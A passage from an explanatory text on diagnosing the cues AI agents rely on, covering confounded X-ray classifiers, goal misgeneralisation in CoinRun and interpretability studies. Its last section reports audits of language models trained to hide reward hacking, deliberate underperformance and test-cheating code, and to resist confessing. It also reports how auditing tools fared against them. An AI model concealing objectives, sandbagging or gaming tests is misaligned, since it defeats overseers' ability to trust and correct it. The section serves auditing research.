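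The formula works badly when the agent scored barely above random in the original game. The people who played Pong were only 7 points above random in the original, so a change of one point counts as 14%. The formula also doesn't correct for a version that awards more points for the same play. This may have happened in one version of Asterix, where the random player's score rose from 219 to 2,063. Counting events, such as balls returned or levels completed, avoids the problem.

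Suppose a Pong agent averages 16 in the original game, −12 when the opponent freezes, and 15 in a control version where the displayed score freezes instead. A random player averages −20 in all three. As a share of the agent's original 36-point lead over the random player, the score changes by −28/36 = −78% with the frozen opponent and −1/36 = −3% in the control. With 30 episodes per version and a standard deviation of 6, the standard error of the difference between two averages is 6 × √(2/30) = 1.5 points, so the 27-point gap between the test and the control is far too large to be chance. If the agent's paddle also lined up with the frozen opponent, there would be little doubt that the agent relies on the opponent's position.

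Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes don't work well with agents that have a memory, because earlier changes can affect later behaviour. Such an agent should start each test afresh, and a language-model agent should start each one with a fresh context.

The method works for these agents too, with a control in place of the random player. Suppose a support agent decides whether to pass requests to a manager, and its explanations give weight to the customer's email domain. A tester takes 200 old requests, changes the domain in each and runs the agent again. In a control run, the tester changes the request number instead. If 40 decisions change with the domain and 6 with the number, the domain probably accounts for about 34 of the 40. But if the agent can also infer a customer's support contract from the domain, changing the domain is a fat-hand intervention, one that alters more than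 the factor being tested. The tester should then only swap domains between customers with the same contract.

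## Testing whether an unfamiliar correlation holds outside the benchmark

An agent may be right to rely on an odd cue. The Pong agents that followed their opponent's paddle won easily as long as they faced the standard opponent. Once the earlier checks have shown that an agent uses a cue and that the metric is sound, the next step is to test whether the cue will keep working, using data from the settings where people will use the agent or from similar ones.

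### The stability criterion

A cue is trustworthy if it has the same link to the outcome wherever people use the agent. Let Y be 1 if the outcome occurs, C the cue, and E the setting, such as a hospital, a year or a group of users. The criterion is that

P(Y = 1 | C = c, E = e) is the same for every setting e

Some training methods have a similar purpose. Invariant risk minimisation, which Delzer and Bender describe, is meant to make a model use only features that are stable across subsets of the data that arose in different ways.

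Take again the invented classifier that looks for a small bright patch on scans. Testers collect 1,000 scans from each of three hospitals.

| Hospital | Ill patients | Ill, with the patch | Healthy, with the patch | Share of patients with the patch who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (training data) | 360 | 288 | 32 | 90% |
| B | 300 | 240 | 28 | 90% |
| C | 300 | 120 | 120 | 50% |

The patch passes at A and B but fails at C. The standard error of the difference between A and C is about 3.6 percentage points, so a drop of 40 points is not due to chance.

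A cue can also fail the criterion because the disease is rarer. At hospital A, the patch appears in 80% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones. Suppose a screening clinic finds the same two rates, but only 50 of its 1,000 patients are ill. Then 40 ill patients and about 48 healthy ones have the patch, so only 45% of patients with the patch are ill. The patch is as good a sign of the disease as before, and the clinic can compensate by requiring stronger evidence before labelling a scan "ill". At hospital C, the two rates are 40% and 17%, so the patch itself has become a worse sign. Testers should therefore calculate both rates as well as the share in the last column.

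Passing is weak evidence about settings that nobody sampled. Suppose testers randomly choose n of the hospitals that will use the classifier, and the patch passes at every one. The 95% upper confidence limit on the share of hospitals where it fails is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 78% for two hospitals, 26% for ten and 10% for thirty. Collecting more scans from the same hospitals doesn't lower this limit. Testers usually take whichever hospitals will share data, and A and B may have bought their scanners from the same company. It is better to choose settings that differ in whatever might have produced the cue.

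### X-rays that reveal their hospital

The standard example of a cue that fails at new sites comes from chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The researchers trained one network on the NIH and Mount Sinai data together.

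| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The first figure, 0.931, is higher than the others because the hospital alone predicts pneumonia well in the combined data. If you pair each patient who has pneumonia with each patient who doesn't, the one with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH in roughly 73% of pairs, so ranking by hospital gets those right. In another 25%, both patients are from the same hospital, and guessing gets half of those right. That makes an AUROC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a rule that ignored the image. The network did no worse in Indiana than within either of its training hospitals, so the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 is mostly due to the first figure being inflated.

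To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and NIH. In every set, 5% of all patients had pneumonia. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network's AUROC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, AUROC rose to 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Since little else differed between the training sets, this is strong evidence that networks use the hospital as a cue when it predicts the disease. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images from there showed pneumonia.

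The heat map often used to illustrate this case, which highlights a metal token in the corner of an X-ray, came from a separate network that the researchers had trained to identify the hospital. It therefore doesn't show that the pneumonia network used the token. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because on average 73% of the regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues suggest that differences in image processing or compression may explain this.

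Even a single hospital can contain several settings. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from those taken in its emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% versus 32.8%). The researchers later discovered that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, one of which stored its images with inverted colours.

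Tissue slides also carry such signatures. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) cites work by Howard and colleagues in which a model identified which institution had supplied a slide, with an AUROC of up to 0.998. Later research found the same signature in current pathology foundation models, which are large networks that developers adapt to many tasks. A model that can recognise the institution could use that information to make a diagnosis, but doesn't necessarily do so. Howard and colleagues recommend putting all of an institution's slides in either the training data or the test data, so that recognising an institution from training doesn't help on the test.

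Some cues pass the stability test everywhere but are still useless. X-rays of a collapsed lung often show the chest tube that doctors inserted to treat it. Zech and colleagues point out that a network could learn to detect the tube and then miss emergency department patients who don't have one yet. The link between tubes and collapsed lungs might hold at every hospital. As with the sepsis models that relied on doctors' orders, the problem is what the metric measures.

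### Interpreting results from a new site

An agent's overall score at a new site can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the cue. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network on NIH images and tested it on images from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. On the findings each data set shared with NIH, average AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. The rise may be due to better labels, since five radiologists agreed on each label in Hanoi, whereas software extracted the NIH labels from written reports. A network could lose a useful cue and still score higher if the labels improved enough, so testers should measure the correlation between the cue and the outcome at each site.

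AUROC also does not show changes in a model's decisions, because it only measures how well the model ranks patients. At Stanford, the network still ranked patients well for fluid in the lungs (AUROC 0.83). But with the cut-off the researchers had chosen on NIH data, it detected only 0.8% of the patients with this condition, compared with 42.4% at NIH. Chapagai and colleagues recommend choosing the cut-off again on a local sample.

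The study also tested whether an attribution map's concentration on the chest, a cue people use to judge networks, distinguishes a network's correct positive findings from its false alarms. It did not at NIH (AUROC 0.484, about chance), but it did to some extent in Hanoi (0.618). In a rule fitted at NIH to combine the cue with the network's confidence, more concentrated maps counted slightly against a finding. In Hanoi, more concentrated maps were instead associated with correct findings, and adding the maps made the rule worse.

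Most of this reversal probably came from the mix of cases. Within a single type of finding, the median AUROC was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, so the maps were barely better than chance at either site. The hospitals differed in which findings the network reported and how often each was wrong. Such differences can distort any test of stability, so it makes sense to compare similar cases before concluding that a cue has changed. Chapagai and colleagues did not investigate which hospital markers their networks used.

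An agent can do well at a new hospital without using signs of disease, because the new hospital may have the same confounder as the old one. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that several systems relied on confounding factors and failed at new hospitals, but they also warn that external testing alone is not enough.

Editing images can help reveal which correlations a classifier relies on. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add one disease to real X-rays and checked how classifiers' predictions for other diseases changed. In all the classifiers they tested, some predictions responded to diseases they were not meant to detect. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the prediction for hernia. Relying on such correlations is risky because diseases that tend to occur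 together in one population may not do so in another.

Some of the changes may have been justified, since the generator often added an enlarged heart when asked for a different disease (in 35 to 50% of cases for most diseases). But adding edited images to the training data improved AUROC at outside hospitals by 1 to 11% for five of six diseases, which suggests that the problem was real. However, because each edit added only one disease, the new classifier tended to underestimate one disease when another was present.

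### The agent that ran past the coin

In CoinRun, a platform game, a character starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

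The reward was correct throughout, so checking the metric would not have revealed a fault. Running to the right and going to the coin earned the same reward in every training level. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but behaves as if it had a different goal. Here, the correlation between reaching the right-hand end and succeeding held in every training level but failed when the coin moved.

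Counting how often an agent gets the coin can mislead, because an agent that ignores the coin sometimes runs into it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 56%. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would collect an invisible coin by accident. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than this calculation predicted, so it did not ignore the coin completely.

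When training does not separate two cues, it is hard to predict which one an agent will follow, and the only reliable way to find out is to test that agent. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

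An odd cue may also be left over from an earlier stage of training, so it is worth checking whether the cue was useful then. Brown and Young trained most of their agents to reach one object and then a different one. These agents kept some preference for features of the first object, even when the second did not share them.

A similar problem can affect agents that answer questions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent rewarded according to an evaluator's judgements may learn to predict those judgements instead of answering honestly, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. To find out which the agent has learned, testers need questions that they can answer correctly but the evaluator would get wrong.

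### Training on levels that separate the goals

One remedy is to train on some levels where the two goals require different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. The training levels don't have to include every possible coin position. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

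*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few levels that separate the goals may not be enough. If an agent can earn at most 1 in a level, and only 1% of levels separate the goals, an agent that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the best possible, it can end with an agent that pursues the wrong goal. The same can happen whenever the share of separating levels is no larger than the margin at which training stops.

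In three maze games, agents given standard training kept pursuing the wrong goal until enough levels distinguished it from the right one. This took about 10% of levels in two of the games and about 1% in the third, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun may not be enough for other tasks.

One proposed solution is to choose training levels by regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the agent's actual return. An agent that ignores the true goal may lose only 0.01 on average, but its regret can be as high as 1 in a level where the true goal and the correlated goal require different behavior. A method that selects levels with high regret will therefore use these levels more often. In a game where a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked when only 1% of levels separated the two goals.

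These methods require an estimate of the best possible return, which is difficult to make when agents rarely achieve it. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, one regret-based method did worse than standard training because its estimates were poor. A method that only reuses existing levels can't find separating levels if there are none among them, although one that edits levels may create them. The reward also has to be correct in these unusual levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, but its designers may not have considered them.

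Levels where the correlation fails can be used both to fix an agent and to diagnose it, so testers should keep some of them out of training, preferably ones of a different kind from the rest. Otherwise, good results might only show that the agent has learned the particular exceptions it was trained on.

### A warning sign from small networks

Collecting data from new sites can take months. A quicker check is to train a much smaller network on the same data. If the task is hard and the small network does almost as well as the large one, the data may contain a cue that makes the task easier than it should be.

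Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, planted a cue in photographs from 200 categories by giving all the images in a category the same distinctive texture. They then compared a network with one small convolutional layer to a larger one with ten layers.

| Training images | Test images | Small network's accuracy | Larger network's accuracy |
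|---|---|---|---|
| With the texture cue | With the texture cue | 0.701 | 0.880 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.085 | 0.414 |
| With the texture cue | Ordinary | 0.007 | 0.005 |

The small network was 80% as accurate as the larger one with the cue, but only 21% as accurate on ordinary images. The last row shows that the cue was a shortcut for both networks, since guessing would give an accuracy of 0.005.

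However, a small gap between the networks can also mean that the task is easy. In the same paper, the small network's accuracy was 0.970 on handwritten digits with a planted colour cue, compared with 0.999 for the larger one, and the figures on ordinary digits were 0.908 and 0.996. Someone who saw only the ordinary digits might have suspected a shortcut where the researchers had not planted one. A simple cue can also be valid, as colour is for judging whether a banana is ripe. A small gap is therefore a reason to look for an easy cue and test its stability, but it can't show that the cue is unreliable.

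The size of the small network matters too, and Dagaev and colleagues say there is no sure way to choose it. A network that is too large may learn the features people want the agent to use, while a linear one may weigh the cues differently from the agent. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which models were given two cues, one easier to extract but less predictive of the label. Deeper networks tended to rely too heavily on the easy cue, while linear models did so much less. The paper also points out that when two cues are correlated, even the best possible classifier relies on both to some extent, so using the easier one is not in itself a fault.

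The small network can also help find the images that contain a misleading cue. In another experiment, Dagaev and colleagues planted a cue in 30% of the training images and recorded how much probability the small network gave to each image's wrong label. From these probabilities alone, they could tell with about 91% accuracy which images had the cue. With a large network, accuracy was 70%, the same as assuming that no image had the cue, because the large network had also learned the images without it. For a real data set, it therefore makes sense to start by inspecting the images that the small network gets right with high confidence.

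### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

People can't inspect a cue they can't see. In an adversarial example, a tiny change to an image, invisible to people, makes a network give a different answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that in these cases, which many had regarded as mistakes by the network, the network is often responding to patterns that do predict the right answer but that people don't notice.

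They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another category at random, such as "frog".
2. Change the image very slightly so that a trained network classifies it as a frog. It still looks like a dog to people.
3. Label the changed image "frog".
4. Do the same for all the other training images, then train a new network on them.
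5. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

Almost all the training labels look wrong to people, but the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained in the normal way. In a stricter version, the researchers always replaced a category with the next one on the list, so every dog was labelled "frog". A network that had learned from the visible shapes would call real dogs frogs and get everything wrong. The new network still got 43.7% right, so the invisible changes must have contained information about real frogs.

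This is good evidence that an agent can succeed by using patterns that look like noise to people. An attribution map that highlights an apparently empty area might therefore be faithful. But the ordinary photographs came from the same collection as the training images, so the experiment does not show that the patterns would work elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues list patterns almost invisible to people among the possible sources of shortcuts.

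Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning*, replied that these patterns could predict well whether they are real features of the world that science could investigate or artefacts of the way networks process images. Artefacts can be useful too, if people understand how they arise. For example, an ambulance's siren changes pitch for a listener as it passes, although the siren itself does not change. Someone who knows the cause can use the change in pitch to work out the ambulance's speed.

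Later work suggests that the answer varies from pattern to pattern. In a published discussion of the experiment, Preetum Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that fooled a network but taught a new network nothing useful about ordinary images, so some adversarial examples just reflect a network's mistakes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that the invisible patterns were much less useful to networks that had learned from images without labels. This makes it more likely that the patterns depend on a particular way of training, although a pattern can predict the right answer even if some networks don't learn it.

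When diagnosing an agent, whether a pattern is stable matters more than where it came from. The X-rays in Zech and colleagues' study contained partly invisible signs of which hospital they came from, and these signs predicted pneumonia well until the hospital changed. An invisible pattern in a scan could be an early sign of disease or a trace of the software that compressed the file. One can test for a software trace by processing the same scans with another hospital's software. If the agent's accuracy falls much further than a radiologist's, the agent was probably relying on something the software changed. This could still be a real sign of disease that the new software removed, so the next step would be to compare ill and healthy patients whose scans went through the same software.

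## Working out an unfamiliar strategy so that people can check it

An unfamiliar cue may predict success at every site that testers try and still fail at the next one. If people understand why the cue works, they can also work out where it should stop working. To find out why it works, they can trace the agent's computation, or learn to recognise the cue themselves and study it without the agent. Both approaches have helped with agents that were right for reasons people did not expect. Looking inside an agent has so far been less useful for exposing strategies that developers would not want.

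### A network that adds by turning round a circle

In modular addition, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. On a clock, seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because 15 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs, and it got nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs.

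A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the sum was 113 or more. The network instead converted each number into sines and cosines at a few particular frequencies. These are part of a sound method, but an explanation that listed them would look like evidence of a fault because they have no obvious connection with adding whole numbers.

The method treats each number as an angle. Let w be the angle for one step, which is 30° on a 12-hour clock. Adding two numbers then means turning through both angles, and the network can calculate where the turn ends from the sines and cosines of a and b:

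cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a whole number of turns, which happens only when c is the correct remainder.

For 8 + 7 on the clock, the angles are 240° and 210°, with cosines −0.5 and −0.866 and sines −0.866 and −0.5. The cosine of the total is 0.433 − 0.433 = 0, and the sine is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The answer 3 has an angle of 90°, with cosine 0 and sine 1, so its score is 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. The answer 4 scores 0.87, and 9, which is opposite 3, scores −1.

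With 113 possible answers, a single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. The network therefore used five frequencies, with w equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 360°/113, and added up the scores. For example, 70 + 60 = 130, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113. At the first frequency, the right answer, 17, scores 1 and the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, 17 scores 5 in total and 25 scores only 1.4.

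### Confirming the mechanism

Nanda and colleagues first noticed repeating patterns in the network's weights and activations. These patterns suggested what method the network used but did not show that it depended on that method. To test this, they removed or replaced parts of the computation and measured the loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. A lower loss is better, and guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.7.

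| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 units in its middle layer with simple formulas in sines and cosines | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the sine and cosine directions for the five frequencies in that layer's output | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

The last two rows are the most informative. Removing the five frequencies made the network worse than guessing, so it needed them. Keeping only those frequencies halved the loss, so it needed nothing else. The rest was probably left over from memorising. When the researchers removed frequencies from the final scores one at a time, removing any of the five raised the loss considerably, while removing any other did not raise it.

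The same approach can distinguish memorising from a general method before the test score does. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the network's performance on new pairs hardly changed, but removing the five frequencies increasingly harmed its performance on the training pairs. This shows that the network was already coming to depend on the general method.

Someone who understands the method can prove that it gives the right answer for every pair without testing them all. Testing all 12,769 pairs would also be easy here, but most tasks have too many possible inputs for that. The proof covers only the ideal method, so people still need experiments like the ones in the table to show that the network follows it closely.

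A mechanism found in one network may not apply to another that does the same task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can solve modular addition without these identities. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the identities in a very different type of network, which produces its answers as images.

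Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took a lot of manual work, even though the network had only one layer and one task. For large models, researchers usually trace single decisions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their trace suggested that the model first identified Texas and then Austin. When they replaced the internal feature for Texas with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the trace had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed in this way.

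The researchers obtained that trace from a replacement model, trained to imitate the original but built so that people could see its components. The trace could have described only the replacement. They reduced this risk by measuring how the change affected the original model's answer. Written descriptions of activations take less work, but they can identify an internal state without explaining what it does.

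### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human knowledge of the game, and became stronger than any person. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for chess ideas that people did not know and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

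They extracted the ideas, which they call concepts, in four steps:

1. Find positions in which two versions of AlphaZero of different strength prefer different moves. The program probably learned the ideas behind the stronger version's choices late in training.
2. For each position, take the continuation that the search chose and some that it rejected, and record the network's activations z after each move.
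3. Look for a vector v with few non-zero entries for which the product v·z is higher along the chosen continuation than along the rejected ones at every step. If the plan works by avoiding something, the product should be lower instead.
4. Search for other positions in which the same vector separates the chosen continuation from a rejected one. These positions serve as examples of the concept.

This produced many concept vectors, some of which represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The researchers therefore tested whether each concept could be taught. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. A useful concept should help the student more than the same amount of training on random positions from AlphaZero's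 games. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network, and checked which set of activations could better reconstruct each concept's vector. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always did better, which removed another 27.1%. Out of 1,000 original vectors, about 17 would pass both filters. A concept that passes the novelty filter is uncommon in a sample of human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them, but some player may still have had the idea.

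The four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers did not name or describe the concepts for them, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
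| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. If studying the solutions had no effect, at least 8 of the 10 scores that changed would still rise about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if each concept counts as one observation, these rises and falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the evidence is weaker than the reported standard error suggests.

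The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as to look for strange moves whenever the researchers gave them a puzzle. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it less likely with players who routinely look for such moves. They made a comparison with random positions for the student networks, but a control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions would help to settle the question. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

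One puzzle shows how people can check an idea without having a name for it. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, to attack a knight. After Black drove the bishop away with a pawn, AlphaZero put it on the square that the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, so the detour was useful even though it looks like a wasted move. A few moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would have lost the game if the pawn had stayed where it was. Anyone with a chess program can check this by comparing the two positions, which differ only in that pawn.

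This kind of check is easy in chess because people can play out a continuation as often as they like, whereas in medicine they have to wait for patients' outcomes.

### A tissue feature that pathologists learned to score

*Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021) describes a model that uses microscope slides of patients' tumours to predict how long they will survive. The researchers clustered parts of the images by appearance and looked for clusters associated with high predicted risk. The cluster with the highest predicted risk showed tumour cells next to fat, and they called it the tumour-adipose feature.

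The paper gives several possible reasons why this feature predicts survival. Fat near the tumour might be a sign of obesity or inflammatory bowel disease, which could affect survival. The fat cells might help the cancer grow, as researchers have suggested for other cancers. Or the feature might show that the tumour has an irregular edge and is spreading into the surrounding tissue.

These explanations make different predictions. If obesity is the reason, the feature should predict much less among patients of similar weight. If the irregular edge is the reason, the feature should add little once pathologists have recorded the shape of the edge. People could propose these tests only because they had a visible feature to start from.

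Pathologists later learned to recognise and score the feature themselves, and their scores also predicted survival, according to *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker in colorectal cancer* (2024). The paper compares the feature with SARIFA, a marker that pathologists had found independently. Pathologists record SARIFA when tumour cells touch fat cells with no connective tissue between them. The two markers have a lot in common, and research has linked SARIFA to changes in fat metabolism and the immune response.

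This is good evidence that the model found something real. Pathologists who score a slide by eye can't see the traces of scanners or image compression that the pneumonia networks probably used. A pathologist's score could still predict survival for an indirect reason, for example if doctors gave patients with the feature different treatment. The 2021 paper names treatment as a confounder that is hard to control for.

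The evidence on SARIFA has since grown, but this weakness remains. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, reports that several independent deep-learning studies have linked contact between tumour and fat to worse outcomes at multiple centres. Patients with widespread contact did worse than those with contact in a few places, as one would expect if the contact itself mattered. But all the SARIFA studies in the meta-analysis were retrospective, meaning that researchers looked back at patients who had already been treated.

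A team that has taught people a new cue can also find out how much of the model's success the cue explains. Suppose pathologists check slides from 500 patients at a new hospital for the cue, without seeing the model's predictions. They find it in 150 patients, of whom 60% survive for five years, compared with 80% of the other 350. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 29, so the cue predicts survival at that hospital when people score it.

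The pathologists' scores alone predict who will die with an AUROC of 0.61. If the model's AUROC is 0.62, and falls to about 0.5 among patients with the same score, the feature explains nearly all of the model's predictive power. If the model's AUROC is 0.72, the model is also using something the scores don't capture, so the team would have validated the feature but not the model.

### Auditing models that hide a strategy

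AlphaZero, the tumour model and the network that did addition all used strategies worth learning. The same methods should also help people find bad strategies, including ones that do not appear in a language model's own explanations. Researchers test this by training a model to use a bad strategy and asking investigators to find it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This shows that people can uncover a hidden objective, but four teams and one model are too few to show which methods work best. The teams also couldn't repeat the exercise once they knew the answer. In another 2025 audit, by Taylor and colleagues,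 investigators who could only exchange text with the models could not identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or writing code that passes a programming problem's tests without solving the problem. They taught half of the models their behaviour through example conversations and the other half through documents that described it, and they trained all the models not to confess. They replaced the human teams with a language-model agent, Claude Haiku 4.5.

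The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue plain text, with a second model writing the texts | 58.0% |
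| Have the model write the user's messages, with a second model's help | 53.2% |
| Supply the opening words of the model's answer, with a second model's help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the second model | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Push the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools didn't use the model's internals. How an investigator uses a tool also matters a lot, since the same techniques were useless when the investigator had to write the inputs itself. In two thirds of the investigations where it could have tried continuing plain text, it never did.

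The five tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference (34.4%, compared with 33.5%) on models that had learned from conversations and had the same training against confession. When the researchers also penalised confessions during training, these tools slightly lowered the investigator's success rate on both kinds of model, by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points.

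A tool could produce good evidence without helping the investigator, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into a small number of features that people can label. On the models that cheated on programming tests, it highlighted a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a useful clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

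Tools could also mislead. When the tool steered models' activations towards honesty, the models often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads. When the investigator read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as without them.

In some cases, internal tools helped a lot. One group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one such model, the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, and 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. But supplying the opening words of the model's answers worked in 15, so looking inside the model was not necessary.

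These results may not apply to a deployed agent. Sheshadri and colleagues say that behaviours added by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually. They also expect the tool-to-agent gap to narrow as investigators become more capable, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was already well behind the best models by late 2026. An investigation counted as successful if one of ten guesses was right, but someone diagnosing a real agent has to work out which guess is right.

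### What internal methods add to examples and explanations

An internal method can appear useful when asking the model a few questions would have revealed the same thing. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by varying how well models explained themselves. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten fields of information. Each model followed a randomly chosen rule that used one to four of the fields. A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, a third learned no explanations, and a third learned to give false explanations based on fields the rule didn't use.

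GPT-5.1 received ten examples of each model's decisions and tried to write down the rule. GPT-4.1 then used that rule to predict 90 other decisions. The table shows the share of correct predictions, depending on what else GPT-5.1 received. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Additional information | Models with no explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
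| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients for each field | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching, a related attribution method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
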